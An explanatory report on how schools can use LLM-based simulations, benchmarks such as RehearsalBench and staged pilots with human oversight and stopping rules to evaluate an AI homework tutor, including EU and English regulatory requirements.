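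According to the Boston Teachers Union, the Boston Area Research Initiative's *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (2018) found that pupils travelled slightly less far under the policy, pupils in Black and Latino neighbourhoods had less access to top-tier schools, and segregation rose by a small but statistically significant amount. *Measuring Access to High-Quality Schools* (Anderson, 2018) reports that the policy did not significantly reduce inequities in access and in some cases increased them.

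Daniel O'Brien, a lead author of the evaluation, explained in Northeastern Global News that a city without good schools in every area can't offer equal access to them. All eight plans divided access to the same schools in different ways, so even a perfect ranking could have identified only the least unequal plan. A school that simulates four ways of supervising an AI tutor has the same problem if its pupils lack a mathematics teacher.

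### RehearsalBench: can LLMs forecast a change?

In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and give the work to an AI voice bot. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed its decision. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, November 2026) cites this case as an example of a change whose effects managers had to predict. The benchmark tests whether LLMs can make such predictions for simulated bank contact centres.

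The simulator represents each customer as a call with an arrival time, a type, a length and a limit to the caller's patience, rather than as an LLM. A caller who waits beyond that limit hangs up and may ring again. Siddiqui and Perera calibrated these quantities on one bank's records from January to June 1999. They then gave the simulator the recorded call times and staff numbers for July to December, and did the same for a different bank's consumer-loan line from 2001 to 2003. They report that the simulator reproduced the overall outcomes in both cases, but give no figures for how closely.

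This test covers the ordinary running of a contact centre. The banks didn't have an AI voice agent, so their records can't show what one would do. Siddiqui and Perera therefore assumed its effects, using published figures where these existed and wide ranges where they didn't. In their simulated banks, the voice agent resolves between 14% and 36% of calls, a range based on a 2024 customer survey. Similarly, a school's records from before it had an AI tutor wouldn't show the tutor's effects.

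Ten LLMs acted as managers of 14 fictional banks, with two attempts at each bank. Each LLM first read 26 weeks of reports, the staff rota, the costs and what departments such as finance wanted. It could pay for more evidence, such as a two-week simulated pilot for $15,000, before choosing a plan. In a fresh conversation, every LLM forecast the effects of the same list of changes, giving a best estimate and a range for each. The simulator ran all the options on the same 200 sequences of calls, so comparing paired runs could separate a plan's effect from luck.

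Every LLM's predictions, averaged over its attempts, had the right direction for every change on the list. Some of the directions weren't obvious. For example, coaching the staff made more callers hang up in the simulation because it took staff away from the phones.

**Size.** All the LLMs exaggerated the same three effects:

| Change | Effect | In the simulator | LLMs' average forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
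| AI assistance for staff | Shorter calls | 8.6 seconds | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds |
| Offering to call customers back | Shorter waits | 0.2 seconds | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat contacts | 0.10 percentage points | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points |

The LLMs overstated the rise in repeat contacts about five-fold. Siddiqui and Perera suggest that exaggerated claims in the suppliers' documents may have misled the LLMs, but they haven't tested this explanation, and it doesn't explain well why the LLMs also exaggerated a drawback.

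The "true" figure of 0.10 also depends on what Siddiqui and Perera assumed about voice agents. If real voice agents annoy customers more than the simulated ones do, the LLMs' forecasts could be closer to reality than the simulator's figure. The result establishes that the LLMs disagree with the simulator, but only data from real contact centres could show which is right.

Seven LLMs chose plans worth 5% to 7% of the cost of making no change. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 6.8%, and in half its attempts its plan beat the best one that a computer search found among 540 options. At one bank, where the finance team wanted to cut payroll by 10%, it found that almost 16,000 weekday calls had arrived between 9 p.m. and midnight, when nobody was working. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks, and did not promise the payroll cut.

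Good forecasts didn't guarantee good plans. GPT-6 Luna forecast the effects of the listed changes about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, but its own plans yielded a gain of only 0.7%, and in 43% of its attempts they did worse than doing nothing. No LLM explicitly recommended keeping things as they were, even at two banks where no available plan reliably did better. A school that asks an LLM how to improve its homework scheme should therefore include "change nothing" among the options and simulate it too.

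### What the correlation of 0.92 means

Siddiqui and Perera then asked twelve LLMs to forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made, using only the information available beforehand. Sixteen of the changes were in software teams that adopted AI coding tools, nine were at government contact centres, six came from randomised workplace trials and two were at the American bank whose records had helped to validate the simulator. The LLMs' ranking on these real changes was almost the same as their ranking on the simulated banks, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

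This figure compares two rankings of forecasters, so it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a real change shortens waits by 10 seconds, and three LLMs predict 20, 40 and 80. If they finish in the same order on the simulated banks, the correlation is 1, although all three forecasts are badly wrong. The simulator was not used to forecast the 33 changes, and no real contact centre carried out any of the simulated plans. The correlation could help a manager decide which LLM to consult, but the manager would still have to find out whether that LLM's plan works.

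The ranking is also less certain than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the simulated scores. Removing just the two changes at the American bank lowers the correlation to 0.73. The scoring rewards an LLM for giving ranges of the right width as well as for good estimates, and LLMs whose ranges were reliable in one setting tended to do well on this in the other. Siddiqui and Perera accept that this may explain part of the agreement.

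The real changes provide some direct evidence in the LLMs' favour. At least eight of the twelve scored better than a forecast of no effect with a sensible range around it. LLMs can therefore help with predictions about an organisation, at least for changes like these. Most of the changes were in software and customer service, and none of the four sources was a school.

The benchmark's call records are more than twenty years old, from a time when customers had no smartphone app to try before ringing, which limits what others can build on it. Siddiqui's company, Afterflow, has published the results but keeps the simulator, the scoring code and the details of the real changes private to protect future tests. So outside researchers can't yet repeat the work or try different assumptions about voice agents.

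### Reproducing an effect without reproducing people

RehearsalBench uses LLMs as managers and has simple simulated callers. A simulated school would also use LLMs to play the people affected by a change. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested how well LLMs simulate people in nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how high to bid. Several research groups had recently repeated the experiments with people, which provided good human data for comparison. Eleven LLMs received the same instructions as the human participants.

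The stronger LLMs reproduced most of the published effects. Qwen-72B matched seven of the nine experiments, meaning that its results showed each effect in the same direction and at a strict level of statistical significance. The smaller Qwen-7B matched three. These LLMs are now old, and newer ones might do better. But the original experiments date from 2000 to 2016, so some of the effects the LLMs reproduced may have been described in their training data.

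The LLMs again matched the direction of a human error but not its size. In one experiment, participants predicted the next day's demand for a product from its past demand. When demand was stable, people reacted too strongly to the latest figure, and all the LLMs did the same to a lesser degree. On a scale where the ideal response is 0, people scored 0.59, Qwen-72B scored 0.40 and GPT-4 scored 0.16. A school that used these models to predict how far teachers would overreact to one bad evening would underestimate the overreaction.

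The size of an effect could also change with the prompt. In a stock-ordering experiment, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model ordered 9.20 units on average when the business paid for its own stock and 7.93 when customers paid in advance. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to explain its reasoning first, the averages rose to 9.96 and 9.51. Both were closer to human orders and still differed in the right direction, but the difference shrank from 1.26 units to 0.45.

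The LLMs' answers also varied too little. In four of the experiments, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap between the LLaMA model's answers and people's. Adjusting the settings that control randomness in an LLM's output narrowed the gap more consistently than asking for reasoning did. Choosing those settings requires human data to compare against, which a school will have for its current practice but not for a scheme it hasn't tried.

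### Checking each role separately

The LLMs had most difficulty when several of them had to interpret one another's behaviour. No LLM fully reproduced the results of an experiment in which four customers decided in turn whether to buy a product. Some of them might know whether it was good. The others saw only how long they would have to wait for delivery, which was longer if more people had already bought the product. A long wait could therefore suggest that the product was good, and a short wait that it was bad.

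Simulations of this experiment failed for different reasons:

- With the smallest LLaMA model, the informed customers made the sensible decision only 39% of the time. The queue then contained hardly any information, so the other customers could not have learned from it however clever they were.
- Qwen-32B's uninformed customers understood that a long queue can be good news. When informed customers might be present, the share who bought despite a three-week wait rose from 1% to 51%. But almost all of them also bought when there was no queue, and so missed the warning.
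- GPT-4's uninformed customers did the reverse. They became suspicious of a short wait but treated a long one only as a nuisance.

The experiment did not replicate in any of the three cases, and that result alone does not show which role to repair. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise checking separately whether each role sends the signals that others rely on, reads their signals correctly and decides in line with the mechanism under study.

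In the homework scheme, the school leader audits the teacher's edits and may change the rules in response. A modeller could give the simulated teacher 50 drafts that real teachers have already reviewed and compare the edits. The modeller could separately give the simulated leader real audit records from a bad month to see whether it detects the problem. Separate tests help because a simulated leader who does nothing may be behaving reasonably if the simulated teacher edits at random.

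### When the model already knows the outcome

A natural way to test a simulated school is to have it "predict" something that has already happened. The test is invalid if the LLM's training data included the outcome, a problem called leakage. For example, a school might use its simulation to forecast the outcome of the LearnLM trial. The results have been public since December 2025, so a newer LLM may be repeating its training data when it predicts that pupils do slightly better with the supervised AI tutor.

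*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) shows how leakage can be mistaken for learning. An LLM played the staff of one technology company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, the company received a briefing limited to facts from before the period began, then decided what to build. For the six periods that began between 1990 and 2020, the same LLM scored the decision against what really happened and recorded lessons for the company to use later.

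The company's scores rose over those six periods in all four runs, but the judge also tended to find more signs of hindsight in periods with higher scores. The correlation was 0.58 after Ghosh adjusted for differences between runs. The company may have learned from its lessons, or the LLM may have had more information about recent technology, making it easier to name the winners. Ghosh states that historical periods can't separate these explanations. There were also only four runs, and they weren't fully independent because the later ones had probably been exposed to records of the first.

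Leaving later facts out of the briefing did not solve the problem, because hindsight can also affect which earlier facts are included. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for linked documents at CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. That fact was available in 1990, but few people then would have put it on a short list of important news. Similarly, someone writing a case about a school reform may mention the overworked deputy head only because they know the reform failed.

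The company's foresight, whatever its source, did not lead to good decisions. In all 24 historical decisions, the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming change higher than its choice of what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1990, for instance, one department's memo identified linked documents and a searchable index, but the board chose to build an email gateway. The judge was the same LLM and knew the outcomes, so the pattern may partly reflect how it scores.

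Siddiqui and Perera took more precautions with their 33 real changes. They replaced names, shifted or removed dates, and multiplied counts and durations by hidden factors. Even so, at least one LLM identified the source of 37 of the 38 changes they first considered. They then asked each LLM about the outcomes, including some changes that had never happened to detect made-up answers. They excluded 29 combinations of an LLM and a change where the LLM seemed able to recall the outcome. When they also removed every change whose source an LLM had identified, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

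Pathak and Shi's approach guards better against leakage, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the forecast is made. A school can easily copy it by recording the simulation's forecasts, the date and the exact model version before anyone sees a result. Ghosh also proposes testing LLMs on invented histories and on events that occurred after their training data ends, but has not yet run either test.

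### When people adapt to the new rule

A forecast can be accurate on the first day of term and wrong by the end, because people learn how a rule works and change what they do. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past behaviour may fail under a new policy, because that behaviour depended partly on the old policy.

Under an older school assignment rule called the Boston mechanism, schools first admit the children who ranked them first. A family that lists a popular school first and misses out may then find its second choice full, so cautious families list a safer school first, and their rankings reflect tactics as well as preferences. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, used records from Barcelona to estimate families' preferences and how sophisticated they were in responding to this rule. A forecaster who fed the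 old rankings into a new system would assume that families keep using tactics that no longer make sense.

Pathak and Shi had an easier task because Boston had, since 2005, used an algorithm under which listing a popular school first doesn't reduce a child's chance of getting the second choice. Families therefore had little reason to disguise their preferences before or after the reform. This may be partly why the preferences estimated from old data still worked on the new lists.

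People don't always react to a new rule as strongly as expected. Boston's new website displayed each school's performance tier, and the simple rule implied that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35% did. The comparison covers only the first year, and parents may take longer to learn from one another.

In the homework scheme, suppose the teacher reads only the 120 drafts that the tutor marks as uncertain, which include 9 of the 12 wrong ones. By the earlier calculation, the teacher catches 80% of those 9, and 4.8 wrong drafts reach pupils. After a few weeks, pupils discover that writing "are you sure?" makes the tutor mark its next draft as uncertain, which gets them a human's attention. The number of marked drafts doubles to 240, but the teacher still has time to read only 120. If the extra drafts are all correct and the teacher picks at random,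 the teacher now catches 3.6 errors, and 8.4 reach pupils. The original forecast was right about the teacher and the tutor but failed because pupils used the marking rule in a way nobody had intended.

A simulation can include some of this if its pupils and staff remember earlier evenings and can change their habits. The modeller still has to give them the option, because a simulated pupil who can't question the tutor's answer will never discover the trick. LLMs may also adapt less than people do. Zhang and colleagues examined the LLaMA model's written reasoning and found that the model often responded to uncertainty by settling on one quantity and repeating it, whereas people kept adjusting after each surprise. Simulated teachers with this tendency would make a new rule look more stable than it is.

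A school should therefore ask the modeller for separate forecasts for the first and tenth weeks, and for a statement of what pupils and teachers will have learned in between. If the two forecasts are identical, the simulation probably leaves out how pupils and teachers adapt.

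## Moving from simulation to a pilot in a real school

A simulation is worth running only if its result could change what the school does next. Before the first run, the leader of the homework scheme could write down which results would lead the school to start a pilot, change the scheme or abandon it. If every plausible result would lead to the same pilot, the school can skip the simulation and spend the money on the pilot.

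### What each kind of finding supports

| Finding | Claim it supports | What the school can do now | Next evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure: a message about self-harm reaches nobody when the teacher is absent | The scheme as written can fail in this way | Fix the rule, rerun the test and delay the pilot until it passes | Staff check whether the real software and rota have the same gap |
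| No failure in 300 independent runs | The tested faults rarely cause this failure in the simulation | Start a small pilot, if other simulators agree | Tests with adults playing pupils, then close monitoring with real ones |
| A ranking: reading the marked drafts beats reading a random tenth | One option does better under the assumptions tested | Choose which option to pilot first | A pilot that compares the option with current practice |
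| An effect size: a second teacher halves the wrong messages | The likely direction, and a rough size to plan around | Decide how large the pilot should be | The effect measured in a pilot with a comparison group |

Staff can confirm the failure in the first row by reading the role table. They need to be more cautious about a failure that depends on how a simulated person behaves. If the scheme fails because the simulated teacher stops reading after 40 drafts, the school should ask real teachers to review 40 drafts before abandoning a scheme that might work.

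Simulations often get the size of an effect wrong, so a school should pay for a second teacher based on a forecast only if a benefit much smaller than predicted would still be worth the salary.

### How a university's emergency planners came to trust a simulation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) is a rare account of an institution that changed its plans after using an LLM simulation. From May 2024 to August 2025, the Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with a university emergency-planning team, mainly five staff responsible for preparedness and crisis communication. The team usually started from the previous year's plan and improved it through discussion.

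| Version | Simulated people | Planners' response |
|---|---|---|
| Students react online to a lockdown announcement | 100 | They had no way to check it |
| Students leave a simplified stadium | 500 | It lacked aisles, volunteers and people with disabilities |
| Students leave the university's own stadium | 3,000 | They used it to plan and to train volunteers |
| The same, with families added | Almost 13,000 | It matched an ordinary graduation |
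| Emergencies and alternative plans | Almost 13,000 | They adopted two changes and sent a third for review |

In the final system, an LLM made each person's decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules moved them through the stadium. The first version was about how rumours spread, which the planners cared about, but they couldn't see the private chats where real rumours would circulate. Graduation suited them better because it happens every year and anyone can watch it.

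One director watching the third version noticed that crowds jammed well before the exits, because students heading for distant exits ran into one another. This helped the planners work out where volunteers should stand, and they showed volunteers recordings of the simulation before the May 2025 ceremony. At the ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half of those present were family or friends, and that the worst congestion formed as students went to find them. The simulation did not include families, so the recordings left out the main cause of the congestion.

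The researchers added families to the simulated crowd. In June the planners judged that the simulated crowd left the stadium much as real crowds did, in about 20 minutes, so they trusted the simulation enough to try emergencies. Moving the volunteers, one of the planners' main ideas, barely changed the evacuation time. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time for 80% of people to get out by 23%. A planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it did less well in the simulation and the team dropped it.

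The team then changed its procedures to distinguish between types of emergency. It also changed its guidance so that volunteers would direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat. The proposed new exit went to a formal feasibility review and had not yet been built.

Li and colleagues draw three lessons, one of which is to start with a situation that people can check and move to less familiar ones only after the simulation has matched it. For the homework scheme, the first situation could be an ordinary Sunday on which a teacher answers pupils without AI.

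Another lesson is to show people an early version and ask what is missing. The planners knew that some people would need a ramp, but nobody mentioned it until they saw simulated students all moving at the same speed. Similarly, a teacher watching a simulated evening might point out that some messages come from a parent using the pupil's account.

The third is to develop the simulation and the plans together, focusing on decisions the team has the power to make. The police take command in a bomb threat, which limited what the planners could change. Similarly, a school controls its rota and queue limit but not the supplier's model.

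The planners trusted the simulation more than the evidence justified. The researchers had rebuilt it after watching the May ceremony, so its resemblance to a normal graduation was not a test on new data. The 2026 ceremony would have been a fairer test. Matching a calm crowd is also weak evidence that the simulation can predict how a frightened crowd would behave, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under threat.

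The study also didn't test whether the changes make anyone safer, or whether volunteers act differently in a drill after the new training. It covered one university and didn't compare the LLM simulation with a conventional crowd model, which might also have supported an exit next to the worst congestion. The study is good evidence that a simulation can become useful to planners, but it can't show that their new plans are better.

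### A staged pilot

After silent running, in which the tutor drafts replies that no pupil sees, the homework scheme could go through three stages. Each stage makes as few changes as possible so that the school can tell what caused a problem. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Who takes part | How review works | What the school learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 12 pupils, one teacher | The teacher reads every draft | Real reading times, waiting times and catch rates |
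| Four weeks | The same people | The teacher reads the marked drafts; a colleague reads the rest the next morning | Which errors the marks miss |
| One term | 60 pupils, and 60 others who practise without AI | The better of the two rules, with enough teachers for it | Workload at a larger scale; results on a test without help |

The pilot should use the same measures as the simulation, with the same definitions, and the school should record its forecasts before the pilot starts. Some measures will be uninformative in a small group. If each of the 12 pupils receives ten messages a week, the teacher reads 480 drafts in the four-week first stage. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the teacher catches 80% of those, about one wrong message reaches a pupil, and there is a 38% chance that none does. The school could therefore conclude little from an error-free month and would learn more from waiting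 times and seeded errors.

In a pilot with real pupils, the school can attach seeded errors to invented pupils in the teacher's queue, so that a wrong draft reaches nobody even if the teacher approves it. Teachers should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which drafts contain them.

The school should set its stopping rules beforehand, because people who have spent months on a scheme will be tempted to explain away a bad evening. Some events should stop the pilot at once:

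- A mention of harm doesn't reach a named adult within five minutes.
- The tutor sends a message that the rules should have held back.
- The supplier changes the model without notice.

Other results should pause the pilot for review, such as a queue of more than 20 drafts on two evenings, or a teacher catching fewer than 15 of 20 deliberately planted errors over the four weeks. A teacher who normally catches 80% of errors would have about a 20% chance of failing the error test through bad luck, while one who catches only half would fail it 98% of the time. That false alarm rate is acceptable if failing leads to a review, but not if it ends the pilot or counts against the teacher.

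One named person should be able to halt the pilot without asking anyone, and should be reachable on a Sunday evening, with a deputy for absences. Preferably, this person didn't choose the tutor. The teacher on duty should also be able to pause the pilot. The school needs to decide in advance what pupils will get if the tutor is unavailable, such as written hints that evening and a teacher's help on Monday. Otherwise, staff will hesitate to stop the pilot.

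After each stage, the modeller adds the new data to the simulation. If a teacher needs 25 seconds per draft instead of 15, reading every draft for 120 pupils in the half-hour session would take 17 teachers instead of 10. The school can then drop that option before enlarging the pilot. The modeller should set aside data from some evenings to test the updated simulation. Peng and colleagues add that results from real classes can justify changing the teaching plan as well as the model.

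Even the last stage would be too small to reliably detect most learning gains. With 60 pupils in each group, the school would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the difference in the Medly trial. A single school can find out whether the scheme is workable, but it would need to join with other schools to measure the effect on learning.

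### Who has to be heard

Before starting a pilot, the school has to ask the pupils and parents themselves for consent, because simulated ones can't give it for them. An LLM can write a convincing complaint from a worried father, but only a real parent can insist on an answer or withdraw a child. Families also have to be able to refuse without losing homework help. The school should make a particular effort to reach the families of pupils who need the most help, since simulations tend to represent those pupils worst.

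The school also has to consult its staff, including the safeguarding lead and the technicians. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that tutors asked the government to consult them before it introduced an AI tutoring programme, because they feared the tools would lack human oversight. A simulation with artificial tutors could have estimated the real tutors' workload, but it would not have given them a say in the decision.

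Consulting children is practical. More than 1,000 pupils took part in school discussions during the work on England's current safety standards for AI products, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides about the standards. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) credits discussions with students for many of the changes in the January 2026 version, which added sections on cognitive development, mental health and manipulation.

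A polished simulation can also make people feel that their concerns are already settled. A parent who hears that the school "tested the tutor on 10,000 pupils" may not realise that all the pupils were simulated. Li and colleagues found that fluent, realistic behaviour became a liability when the simulated surroundings lacked detail, because planners couldn't judge where the results stopped applying. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the EDDS Institute makes a similar criticism of approval based on documents, which doesn't test whether a product operates safely in real conditions. Approval based on a simulation report could have the same weakness.

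A simulation can help real people deliberate. Peng and colleagues want the program to show which students gain and which lose under each plan, and to let people change a setting and rerun it during the discussion. At a parents' meeting, for example, someone could ask what happens if the teacher is ill, then rerun the simulation and see the queue grow.

The emergency-planning study supports part of this reply, since its flawed simulations drew out objections that interviews had missed. But those objections came from professionals who planned the event, and the design work focused on them rather than on the students and families in the crowd. The school could show parents a run that fails, state which numbers are guesses, and hold the meeting while it can still change the plan, so that the demonstration doesn't become a sales pitch.

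### What the law requires in the EU

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or monitor students for cheating in tests. As the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), not every AI system used in education is high-risk. A tutor that only explains a question may not be, but one that evaluates pupils' answers to decide what they study next probably is. Having a teacher approve each message doesn't automatically change the classification.

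The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its stated reason is that delays in technical standards and in national systems for checking compliance made the rules more burdensome than expected.

The postponed duties include human oversight. Suppliers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. A school that uses such a system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school would struggle to show that a teacher with 1,080 unread drafts provides effective oversight, so the workload calculation is also useful for legal reasons.

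Other duties already apply. Schools and suppliers have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is weaker than the original duty to ensure that understanding. The Act also bans AI that infers pupils' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

If a high-risk AI tutor isn't yet on the market, its supplier can test it with real pupils outside a regulatory sandbox, normally for up to six months. The supplier needs an approved plan, informed consent, qualified oversight and protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age. Participants must be able to leave at any time, and the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. In countries that have already opened a national sandbox, the supplier can test the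 tutor there instead. If the tutor is already on sale, a pilot is ordinary use, and the school has the usual duties of a user.

Testing a system entirely on simulated pupils before it goes on the market generally falls outside the Act, although data protection law still applies if the simulation uses pupils' records. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act allows real-world testing for this purpose but does not always require it, so a supplier could include simulation results in its evidence. Those results would not exempt the supplier from its other duties.

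### What English guidance expects

The EU Act doesn't govern schools in England. The main guidance there is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026 and written mainly for suppliers. The standards are not law, but many of them overlap with legal duties such as data protection. In its staff training, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), the department advises schools always to follow them.

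Several of the standards would change the homework scheme. Products should send high-risk alerts to the school's safeguarding lead, whose contact details the supplier has to confirm before switching the product on. The homework tutor alerts only the teacher, so the school would have to change the role table. The tutor should give hints first, and a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and have time limits that pupils can't bypass. The school can turn each of these requirements into a pass mark, first in the simulation and then in the pilot.

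The standards call for testing with a diverse and realistic range of potential users, including children when the product is aimed at them. Suppliers should also test new versions before release and support their claims with robust evidence. The standards do not mention simulation. Simulated pupils could help a supplier look for faults, but they can't replace the children whom suppliers are expected to involve.

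Many suppliers have too little evidence of any kind that their products work. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot could not substantiate most companies' claims about their products' impact. In 2025 the government also committed more than £1 million to testing products in schools and colleges, according to the Department for Education's *Expression of Interest*.

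The rules may soon become stricter. On 10 November 2026 the government opened a consultation on a government-run certification scheme for education technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that certification would focus on safety and could become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutors, and *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) adds that companies would have to design products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children. A certificate would apply to the product, so a school would still have to find out whether its own teachers can keep up with the drafts.
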